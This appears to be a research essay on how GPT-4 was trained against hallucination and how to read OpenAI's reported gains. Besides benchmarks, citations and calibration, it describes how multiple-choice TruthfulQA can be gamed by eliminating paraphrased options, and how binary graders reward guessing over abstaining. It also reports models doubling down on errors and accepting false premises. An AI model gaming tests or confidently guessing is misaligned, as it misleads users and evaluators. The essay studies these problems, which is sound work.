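*TruthRL* includes a similar baseline. If Llama 3.1 8B failed a question 256 times in a row, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Training on these demonstrations cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5%, but right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. The TruthRL method did better without this step, and adding it didn't help. The researchers think this is because the check happens only once, while the limits of what the model knows shift during training.

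Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's claim that correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and the more new facts it learned, the more it hallucinated on other questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect. Models therefore seem to both memorise the new answers and generalise from them. This supports OpenAI's choice to use flagged answers in comparisons rather than correct them and use them as demonstrations.

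### Does training on supplied texts help with open questions?

A model that learns not to add information to a council notice may still invent dates for bridges. Avoiding either error requires the model to say less than it could, but it has a text to check against only in the first case.

The most encouraging evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B to write answers using only a given list of claims. On tasks where it had to use every claim, its score, which penalises both additions and omissions, rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. The trained model also did better at some factual tasks. Its score on ambiguous questions, which it answered using retrieved documents, rose from 52.5% to 61.5%. In a task about people's birthplaces, it drafted claims, checked them itself and wrote a final answer from those that passed. Its precision on that task rose from 65.9% to 86.0%.

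In both cases, an earlier step had supplied a text for answering the open question. That is useful for products that search the web, but GPT-4 at launch mostly answered from memory.

The results in *From Refuse to Richness* suggest little direct transfer. Half of the training prompts came with documents. Qwen3-4B became much more faithful to documents, but when it wrote biographies from memory, the share with no unsupported sentences fell from about 10% to under 1%. The researchers explain that the model doesn't know enough about the people, and their training could not change that.

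The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues reports an increase from 5% to 44% for the same model on a similar biography test. The scoring explains part of the difference, because an answer that made no claims counted as correct, and the model declined about 30% of the questions. Its training had also included short factual questions with a reward for "I don't know", so the improvement came at least partly from training on open questions.

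Gains from training can also transfer poorly between tasks that look much more alike. In *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 question-answering examples improved results on those types of question, but results on other tasks barely improved or got worse.

Transfer in the other direction may even be harmful. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports an earlier finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on many answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory and less on the text it is given. Given the news story that misprints the Sydney Harbour Bridge's opening year as 1923, such a model might write 1932, which would be a closed-domain hallucination. The reward model has to learn to tell from the prompt which behaviour to favour, so it needs data of both kinds.

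### Training that makes hallucination worse

Most reasoning models get much of their training from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared such models with versions that don't reason, using two sets of factual questions: SimpleQA, which is very hard, and the easier TriviaQA. Some of their comparisons were:

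| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitating a stronger reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models that went through both stages improved on both sets. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, as did those that only imitated a stronger model. Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention, so the drops don't directly show how much more the models made up. The comparison version is also sometimes a raw pre-trained model and sometimes a finished assistant, so the model pairs differ in more than the training route.

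The weaker models often repeated the same flawed idea in different words or gave a final answer that didn't match their own reasoning. Rewards may partly explain this. When a maths reward is given only for correct answers, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and the control version of TruthRL, which used this type of reward, completely stopped abstaining.

Yao and colleagues also found that the probability a model assigned to its answer became a poorer guide to whether the answer was right, both in models trained by reinforcement learning alone and in those trained only by imitation. The models' internal states held less information about uncertainty too. OpenAI saw a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4 after post-training, so post-training as a whole may have weakened a signal that the hallucination pairs relied on.

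## How to read the gains OpenAI reported

OpenAI published its results on hallucination in the technical report, the system card and two web pages. The figures look inconsistent at first, partly because they use different units and baselines.

| Reported gain | Test | Grader | Baseline | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 percentage points (open-domain hallucination) | Internal, built from flagged answers that OpenAI reviewed and corrected where possible | Comparison with the corrected answers, plus human evaluation | "our latest GPT-3.5 model" | System card |
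| 29 percentage points (closed-domain hallucination) | Internal, contents undisclosed | GPT-4 as a classifier, plus human evaluation | The same | System card |
| 19 percentage points (factuality) | Nine internal sets of adversarial questions | Agreement with humans' ideal answers | The latest GPT-3.5 | Technical report |
| 40% higher (factuality) | Internal adversarial tests | Not stated | The latest GPT-3.5 | Research page |
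| About 60%, up from 30% | TruthfulQA, a public benchmark | The benchmark's answer key | "an earlier version" | System card |

The two 19-point figures probably describe the same tests. In the technical report, OpenAI called the result a gain in accuracy, while in the system card OpenAI described it as a gain in avoiding open-domain hallucinations. These could differ if GPT-4 ever answers "I don't know", which avoids a hallucination but isn't a correct answer. According to the technical report, GPT-4 also beat three earlier versions of ChatGPT, and the gains were significant on all nine topics.

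GPT-4's loop of listing, rewriting and rechecking produced data against closed-domain hallucination, so the relevant gain is 29 points, not 19. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 follows OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5, but that figure is unrelated to hallucination.

The baseline is vague too, because OpenAI had several GPT-3.5 models and didn't specify which was the "latest" one used in the hallucination tests. In a separate comparison, labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of one GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of prompts, but to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 61.1%.

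### Nineteen points or 40%

A score that rises from 50% to 60% has gained 10 percentage points, but it is also 20% higher. *GPT-4*, the OpenAI research page that announced the model, gives the 40% figure without specifying whether it is a gain in percentage points or a relative increase. An OpenAI product page strongly suggests a relative increase, since it describes GPT-4 as "40% more likely to produce factual responses".

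If both numbers describe one average, and GPT-3.5 scored *x*, then:

*x* + 19 = 1.4*x*, so *x* = 19 / 0.4 = 47.5

GPT-3.5 would have scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, so the share of failed answers would have fallen by 36%, from about 52.5% to 33.5%. "19 points better", "40% more factual" and "36% fewer failures" would all accurately describe this result.

OpenAI presumably rounded both numbers. If the absolute gain was between 18.5 and 19.5 points and the relative gain between 39.5% and 40.5%, GPT-3.5 scored between 46% and 49%, and GPT-4 between 64% and 69%. If OpenAI rounded the relative gain to the nearest 10%, the ranges widen to 41–56% for GPT-3.5 and 60–75% for GPT-4.

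All of this is an inference, because OpenAI charted the nine tests but did not print the averages. The inference would be wrong if OpenAI averaged the nine percentage increases instead of comparing two averages. For example, if there were only two tests, and scores rose from 20% to 40% on one and from 80% to 98% on the other, the average score would rise from 50% to 69%. That is a gain of 19 points, or 38%, but the average of the two percentage increases (100% and 22.5%) is 61%.

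A failure rate of one in three also applies only to these tests. OpenAI designed the questions to be adversarial, or likely to cause errors, so users would have seen a lower rate on ordinary questions.

The 29-point gain on closed-domain hallucination isn't enough on its own to calculate GPT-3.5's exact score. But GPT-4 can't have scored above 100%, so GPT-3.5 scored at most 71% and failed at least 29% of the test. InstructGPT, an older model, hallucinated on only 21% of closed-domain prompts in the test by Ouyang and colleagues. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have been worse than its predecessor, so OpenAI's newer test was probably harder, or its grading stricter.

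### How much of the gain came from the hallucination data

GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in at least three ways that could each have reduced hallucination. It was a stronger model after pre-training, it went through more post-training of every kind, and its reward model learned from the hallucination data. OpenAI published only the combined effect.

It is quite possible that much of the 19- and 29-point gains came from a better pre-trained model. Before any of the training against hallucination, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. A model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to make up an answer. The same could apply to questions about a supplied text, because the pre-trained GPT-4 also scored 80.9 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, where GPT-3.5 scored 64.1. Neither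 test measures hallucination, so this evidence is indirect.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the pre-trained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement appeared after RLHF. The gain therefore came from post-training, but OpenAI gave two accounts of which part was responsible. In the system card, it credited its "mitigations on hallucinations" with raising accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. On the research page, it attributed the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to RLHF, "the same process we used with GPT-3.5".

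The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on hallucination data, or if "the same process" loosely meant RLHF in general. But RLHF can produce a jump like this without hallucination data. InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA roughly doubled between supervised training and the end of RLHF, and OpenAI reported no separate procedure for reducing hallucination in that model.

Knowing which model the "earlier version" was would also help in interpreting the 30-point gain. If it was the pre-trained model, the gain covers all of GPT-4's post-training. If it was GPT-4-early, the gain covers only the later safety work, which is closer to the effect of the hallucination data but still includes other training.

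To isolate the effect, OpenAI could have repeated the final stage of training four times from the same starting model:

- without any hallucination data
- with the user flags and human comparisons only
- with the pairs from GPT-4's self-checks only
- with both

Testing all four versions on both kinds of hallucination would also show whether training on supplied texts helps with open questions. This would have been expensive, though much cheaper than pre-training again. OpenAI may have run a version of this test internally, but it did not publish one.

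The experiments on smaller models suggest that data like this reduces hallucination, so it probably helped GPT-4 too. OpenAI did not release enough information to tell whether it accounted for 2 of the 19 points or 15.

### When the examiner helped write the textbook

OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucination both with human evaluators and with GPT-4 as a "zero-shot classifier", meaning that GPT-4 judged answers without being given worked examples. OpenAI did not say which method produced the 29-point gain or how often the two agreed.

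GPT-4 therefore did the checking for the training data and at least some of the grading. OpenAI wrote on the research page that GPT-4 is "surprisingly capable of checking its own work", and offered other developers a template for tests that a model grades.

Random grading mistakes would make the gain look smaller than it was. Suppose the grader catches 80% of hallucinating answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, the invented rates from the earlier calculation. If a share *h* of a model's answers contain hallucinations, the grader reports:

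measured rate = 0.8*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*) = 0.1 + 0.7*h*

The measured difference between two models is 70% of the true difference, so a measured gain of 29 points would correspond to a true gain of about 41 points.

Hallucinations that the checker misses can instead make the scores, and sometimes the gain, look too high. Suppose that out of 100 answers, GPT-3.5 invents a detail in 40 and adds a true outside fact in another 10, and that the checker never counts true facts as hallucinations. It reports a score of 60%, but the real score is 50%. GPT-4's training then removes 29 of the invented details. If the outside facts stay at 10, the checker reports 89% and the real score is 79%. Both scores are 10 points too high, and the 29-point gain is right. However, the training never discouraged outside facts, so GPT-4 might add them in more answers than GPT-3.5 did, say 15. The checker would still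 report a gain of 29 points, but the real gain would be 24.

The human evaluators could have seen what GPT-4 missed, so if the 29-point gain comes from their judgments, most of this worry goes away.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives another reason to trust the 19-point figure somewhat more than the 29-point one. It reports that language models agree poorly with human graders when they judge answers without a reference answer, and much better when they only have to decide whether an answer matches a reference. The nine factuality tests behind the 19-point figure had ideal answers written or chosen by people. In the closed-domain tests behind the 29-point figure, the grader could refer to the supplied text but had to check every claim in the answer against it.

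### Testing a model on questions it has already failed

OpenAI built its open-domain test from real-world data that had been flagged as not factual, and its training data included ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual. OpenAI did not say whether any prompts were in both. If some were, the reward model might have learned to prefer particular answers to test questions, such as 1932 over 1936.

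Even a test with entirely separate prompts would favour GPT-4, because of how the prompts got there. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, so a flagged prompt is one that a GPT-3.5 model probably answered wrongly. To see what this does, take two models, A and B, and 1,000 prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know the answer | 700 | Right | Right |
| Only A knows it | 100 | Right | Wrong |
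| Only B knows it | 100 | Wrong | Right |
| Neither knows it | 100 | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and B correctly answers half of the 200 that A got wrong. A test made of those 200 prompts would give A 0% and B 50%, even though the models are equally accurate on the full set. A test made of the prompts B got wrong would reverse the scores.

The effect is still strong when only part of the test comes from A's failures. If 38% of the prompts come from those failures and the rest are a random sample, A scores about 50% and B about 69%, a 19-point gap between two equally good models.

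The match with OpenAI's number comes from choosing 38%, so it isn't evidence that selection explains the whole gain. GPT-4 clearly outperformed GPT-3.5 on tests not built from GPT-3.5's mistakes, such as MMLU. Selection would also have had less effect because GPT-3.5 wrote fresh answers for the comparison, and a model sometimes gets a question right on a second attempt. If A got 30% of its failed prompts right the second time, its deficit on them would shrink from 50 points to 20. The effect could be weaker still if the flagged answers came from an earlier version of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI could already have fixed some of the errors.

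The word "adversarial" suggests more selection of the same kind, since people who write difficult questions usually try them on an existing model and keep the ones it fails. The straightforward remedy is to also test on prompts chosen without regard to any model's mistakes. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 in 2026 and reported similar gains on representative and flagged prompts, but it published no such comparison for GPT-4.

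### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the only test in the table that outsiders can inspect. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published it in 2021 to measure "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model picks up because people often write them. Its questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. In the original test, models wrote their own answers, and the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models tended to do worst because they were better at imitating what people write.

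There is also a multiple-choice version, in which one correct answer appears among several wrong ones. OpenAI evidently used this version, because it described the task as separating fact from a set of incorrect statements and printed two examples with their options. GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks. Asked about a rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins, the correct answer.

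The rise from 30% to 60% is too large to be chance, because a score of 60% on 817 questions has a margin of error of about three points. But the rise is hard to interpret for several reasons.

OpenAI noted that it "did not check the RLHF post-training data for contamination with TruthfulQA". The benchmark had been public for more than a year, and its questions could have entered that data unintentionally. For example, people may have tried them on ChatGPT and flagged the wrong answers. Some of OpenAI's staff also knew the benchmark well, including Stephanie Lin, who helped create it and is credited with work on GPT-4's post-training data. None of this shows that questions leaked, but OpenAI can't rule it out.

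TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format has a flaw that became widely known only later. The wrong answers are often paraphrases of each other. Since only one option can be correct, a test-taker can rule out any options that mean the same thing without knowing anything about the subject. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the flaw in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025).

Both of OpenAI's printed examples have this flaw. The options for the Elvis question were "Perkins", "Presley", "Elvis Presley" and "His name is Elvis Presley". The last three give the same name, so the answer has to be Perkins. For the question about teaching an old dog new tricks, two of the three options are versions of "you can't", so the answer has to be the other one.

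Turner went through 256 of the questions. Guessing at random would score about 22%, and always picking the odd one out would score 73%. He calculated that a test-taker who also eliminated answers that imply other answers could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions, though he later noted that this is probably a slight overestimate. When he had a language model apply the tricks, it scored about 67%. GPT-4 had scored about 60% when it could see the questions.

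GPT-4 probably didn't rely much on these tricks. It got the Elvis question wrong, and a model that used them consistently would have scored higher than 60%. It may not have been able to use them at all. In the original scoring method, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as its choice, so the options never appear together in the model's input. OpenAI didn't state which scoring method it used.

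The benchmark's creators had seen a draft of Turner's post and responded within a day of its publication. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with only two options per question, one true and one false, matched in length and format where possible. They argued that past scores are probably valid, because nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the full list. If capable models had been inferring the answer from the extra options, they should have done better with the full list.

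This argument rules out heavy use of the tricks but not light use, because guessing is also easier with two options. Take a model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest:

- With two options, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.
- With the full list and no tricks, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 22% = 61%.
- With the full list, picking the odd one out whenever it doesn't know, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 73% = 87%.
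- With the full list, using the trick on a third of those questions, it scores about 70%.

The last of these models gains nine points by gaming the test, but it still scores higher with two options, as the models in the comparison did.

Later work found problems with the two-option version too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%, without seeing the questions. It used only six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and whether they open with a negation. Most of the signal came from negation, which opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. That makes sense for a benchmark about misconceptions, because the true answer is often "No, that doesn't happen".

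This could affect the score of any model that has been through RLHF. Training that makes a model more cautious, and readier to contradict a popular belief, would make it more likely to choose the true answers on TruthfulQA even if it had learned no new facts. The benchmark is meant to reward some of that behaviour, but a model that had learned only the style would get questions wrong when the popular belief is true. The researchers cut the benchmark from 790 pairs to 476 by removing those whose true answer was easiest to guess, and the classifier scored 52.2% on the remaining pairs. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed, which suggests that the flaw affects the models' scores more than their order.

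Some readers doubt that the benchmark can be repaired. One commenter on *Gaming TruthfulQA* called it "actually quite bad", saying that it has only about 800 questions and many are badly labelled. One of the benchmark's creators replied that the commenter had pointed to just one disputed label, and that almost all benchmarks of this kind contain mistakes.

A TruthfulQA score also depends on both what a model knows and whether it gives the truth rather than a popular falsehood, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They think post-training mainly affects the second, and pre-trained models do score well below chat models of similar ability. OpenAI's result fits this, since GPT-4 improved on TruthfulQA only after RLHF. The result is little evidence about invented dates and citations, though, because these aren't popular misconceptions.

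### Whether "I don't know" counts

All the accuracy figures leave open what happened when GPT-4 declined to answer. Suppose a test of 100 questions, with invented results for GPT-3.5 and two possible successors:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy | Hallucinations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | 2 | 53 | 45% | 47% |
| Successor that knows more | 64 | 2 | 34 | 64% | 66% |
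| Successor that is more cautious | 45 | 21 | 34 | 45% | 66% |

Both successors are 19 points better at avoiding hallucinations, but one gains 19 points in accuracy and the other gains none. In the system card, OpenAI described its 19 points as a gain in avoiding hallucinations, which could include abstentions. In the technical report, it defined a perfect score as agreement with humans' ideal answers on every question, so an abstention probably counted as a failure unless the ideal answer was itself an abstention. In that case, the third of GPT-4's answers that were marked wrong would include any questions it declined to answer, and learning when to decline would not have raised its score.

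Two and a half years later, OpenAI's Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep hallucinating after post-training mainly because the tests developers care about reward guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows formally that binary graders reward guessing, as exams with no negative marking do. A binary grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. To maximize its score, a model asked for a stranger's birthday should name a date, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

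Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that declining to answer could score lower than a passable answer containing hallucinations. Language models used as graders may also mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

A blog post that accompanied *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on the difficult SimpleQA questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions and GPT-5 Thinking Mini on 22%, so the older model ranks first on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on only 1%, while GPT-5 Thinking Mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. GPT-5 Thinking Mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

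As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers, tell the model about the penalty, and instruct it to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%. When *t* is 75%, the formula gives 3, although the 2025 version of the paper prints 2.

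Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA results gives the following points per 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts GPT-5 Thinking Mini ahead of o4-mini. The last column is a problem for the proposal, because a model that never answers beats both models at every penalty of 1 or more. The comparison is partly unfair to them, because nobody told them about the penalties. Given a stated confidence target, a well-behaved model would answer only when its confidence met the target, and it would score above 0.

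Kalai and colleagues want these rules added to widely used benchmarks, such as those for coding and mathematics. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

*Nature* has since published the argument after peer review as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Critics and the researchers themselves have raised several objections.

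The idea is old, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. Kalai and colleagues concede that others had already noticed that binary grading doesn't measure hallucination, and Schulman had described the same incentive in his April 2023 talk. The paper by Kalai and colleagues mostly adds the proof about pre-training and the proposal to state the penalties openly.

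Another objection concerns how the theory defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds. That framework defines a fact as any statement that the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, and the objection doesn't affect the argument about grading, which requires only a test with an answer key.

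Kalai and colleagues also list limits of their own analysis. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, or account for hedges, requests for clarification or answers that leave out a doubtful detail. A biography with one false date counts the same as one that is false throughout. This matters for chatbots because their answers are often long.

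The weakest part of the argument is probably the step from tests to training. The proof shows what a model should do to get the highest score on binary tests, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores shaped the models people use. In the blog post, OpenAI wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess. TruthRL's control model did stop abstaining when abstentions scored the same as wrong answers, but that scoring was its training reward, not a benchmark. OpenAI has never disclosed how abstentions fared in the data behind GPT-4's reward.

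## The limits OpenAI stated, and what testers then found

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that GPT-4 still made up facts and tended "to double-down on incorrect information", often more convincingly than earlier models. It suspected that the model's cautious wording might lead people to trust it too much, and it warned that most of its safety work had been in English.

Once GPT-4 was public, researchers could compare it with GPT-3.5 on the same questions, using ones that hadn't been chosen because GPT-3.5 got them wrong. Like OpenAI's 19- and 29-point gains, their results reflect every difference between the models, so they can't show how much the hallucination training data contributed.

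### Invented references

Outsiders found the clearest improvement in references. In the first week of April 2023, about three weeks after the release, Walters and Wilder had each model write 42 short literature reviews for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), on topics such as e-cigarettes and the purpose of Stonehenge. They asked for at least five scholarly references per review, then looked up all 636 in library databases, search engines and publishers' websites.

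| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References given | 222 | 414 |
| Nonexistent works, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Nonexistent journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Nonexistent books | 23% | 8% |
| Nonexistent book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error, such as a wrong date | 43% | 24% |

Together, these rates mean that about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were real and free of substantive errors, compared with 62% of GPT-4's. Nearly four in ten of GPT-4's references still needed correction or deletion. References to book chapters didn't improve, but there were only 33 of them across both models.

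GPT-4 was then available only to ChatGPT subscribers, who paid $20 a month. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, so its users kept getting the worse references.

The problem persisted in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* examined literature reviews by GPT-4o on psychiatric disorders. Even among the cited journal articles that existed, 36% had a wrong digital object identifier, the code that is supposed to lead a reader to the article.

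### Nine tasks, and little change on most of them

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. Programs and language models split each answer into small units and checked each unit against a suitable source. For code, for example, a program looked up every imported package in the public index of Python software. In three of the tasks, the model should decline because the request is based on something false.

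| Task | What the figure counts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | Statements the article doesn't support | 2% | 3% |
| Simplify a text | Statements the text doesn't support | 6% | 5% |
| Write Python code | Imported packages that don't exist | 6% | 4% |
| Write a biography | Unsupported statements | 17% | 13% |
| Count items and list them | Wrong items | 66% | 63% |
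| Answer yes or no and give reasons | Wrong answers | 83% | 86% |
| Find references for a false claim | Prompts answered instead of declined | 67% | 48% |
| Describe a meeting between people who never overlapped | Prompts answered instead of declined | 4% | 0% |
| List more items than exist | Prompts answered instead of declined | 38% | 39% |

On the six tasks that called for an answer, the average hallucination rate was 30% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. The two highest rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the correct answer is always the same within each type of yes-or-no question. Every number in the prime-number questions is prime, for example, so a model that tends to answer "no" will get nearly all of them wrong. The yes-or-no questions come from the same study in which GPT-4 backed up wrong answers with further false claims.

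When asked for references, GPT-4 declined more often than GPT-3.5, and when it answered, it invented 33% of them, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5. Counting a refusal as zero, the average share of invented references per prompt fell from about 42% to 16%. Refusing more often would by itself have produced more than a third of that drop, so the improvement came from both refusing more and inventing less.

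The summaries most closely match the closed-domain hallucination that GPT-4's self-checking loop targeted. Ravichander and colleagues also used OpenAI's strict rule, which counts additions as hallucinations even when they are true. The one-point difference between the models is too small to be meaningful, because GPT-3.5 did the checking and agreed with human labels on only 91 of 100 sampled statements. A public leaderboard that the search company Vectara launched in November 2023 also showed a small gap, with GPT-4 hallucinating in 3.0% of its summaries and GPT-3.5 in 3.5%.

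OpenAI may have measured a 29-point gain because it counted whole answers instead of single statements, which would raise both models' hallucination rates. Its test was probably also much harder than summarising a news article. Both models already did so well on easy summaries that no training could have gained 29 points. The testers may also have used a later GPT-3.5 than the one OpenAI took as its baseline.

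Ravichander and colleagues also read 100 of the hallucinated statements in summaries from the models that did the task well. In 83 of them, the model had misstated something in the article, for example by naming the wrong person. Only 17 added outside information, like the asbestos ban in the council notice, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. So the better models' typical error was misreading the source, and a checker that misreads it the same way is likely to miss the error.

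### Longer biographies with more errors

*FActScore* (2023) tests chatbots on biographies, which they usually write from memory. A language model splits each biography into short facts, such as a birthplace or a job, and a second model checks each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Each chatbot wrote biographies of the same 500 people, and two versions of the automatic checker scored them. *OpenFActScore* (2025) reprints the scores.

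| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies attempted | 84% | 88% |
| Facts per biography | 37.0 | 60.8 |
| Facts supported, checker A | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Facts supported, checker B | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| Supported facts per biography (approximate) | 22–26 | 36–44 |
| Unsupported facts per biography (approximate) | 10–15 | 16–24 |

The last two rows multiply the length by the scores. GPT-4's biographies contained many more correct facts than ChatGPT's, but also many more errors, because they were longer and each fact was about as likely to be wrong. GPT-4 was therefore better for a reader who wanted to learn as much as possible, but worse for someone who planned to copy the text without checking it.

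When *OpenFActScore* repeated the scoring with open models as checkers, both chatbots scored lower, at 46.5% for ChatGPT and 50.1% for GPT-4. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on the checker, and some facts marked "unsupported" are true but missing from the passages it used. The gap between the chatbots was small with all three checkers.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 19-point gain on open-domain questions, but the two tests differed. OpenAI designed its questions to cause errors, and they had ideal answers, so a model got no credit for adding facts. A biography lets the model choose what to mention. GPT-4 may have known more than GPT-3.5 and used the extra knowledge to write at greater length, with riskier details, instead of writing the same biography more accurately.

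### Questions about court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts, without supplying the text. Some questions were simple, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the majority opinion. Others, such as whether the opinion agreed with another case, required knowing what the opinion said.

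GPT-4 did best of the four models but still hallucinated on 58% of the questions with a checkable answer. GPT-3.5 came second, and Meta's Llama 2 was worst at 88%. Dahl and colleagues did not count abstentions as hallucinations, but the models rarely abstained. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, not the one released that March.

The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worst on the lower courts, where most lawsuits are heard. They did barely better than chance at judging whether two cases agreed. Dahl and colleagues concluded that people without a lawyer in a local court, who could benefit most from free legal help, faced the highest risk of being misled.

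### Confident errors and misplaced trust

OpenAI warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a chatbot right about familiar things come to trust it on unfamiliar ones. As an invented example, suppose a model is wrong in 30% of its answers, and users check 60% of its answers and catch every error they check. The errors they miss amount to 12% of answers. If a better model is wrong in 15% of its answers but users check 10%, they miss errors in 13.5%. Whether more errors get through depends on how far checking falls.

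Several of the tests above help explain why people might stop checking. Only 2% of the nonexistent articles that GPT-4 cited were attributed to a nonexistent journal, so a reader who recognised the journal would have had no reason to be suspicious. The errors in GPT-4's biographies were scattered among 36 to 44 correct facts. For *FActScore*, people checked biographies by chatbots other than GPT-4 by hand. The later facts in these were less accurate than the earlier ones, so checking only the first few lines would give too favourable an impression.

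#### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model could compensate by being less confident when it is wrong. Dahl and colleagues tested this by extracting a confidence score for each answer, sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence, and comparing each group's confidence with the share that was right. The average gap is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share right|

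Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The error was 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and the models were always too confident. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 but was more overconfident, which is close to what OpenAI had feared. The result covers only law, where the models did badly, and overconfidence is more likely on hard questions.

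#### False premises

OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4 could be "overly gullible" about obviously false statements from users. Dahl and colleagues asked the models about dissents that judges had never written, and asked when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled. The models often answered with made-up details. Llama 2 scored unusually well, but partly because it claimed that the real case or judge didn't exist, which the scoring counted as rejecting the false premise.

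In the HALOGEN tests, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the false premise in prompts that asked for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". But it rejected almost every prompt about an invented meeting between historical figures.

Training against closed-domain hallucination may even make this harder. Dahl and colleagues point out that a model that prioritizes fidelity to the prompt may repeat a false premise and so produce an open-domain hallucination.

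#### False stories on request

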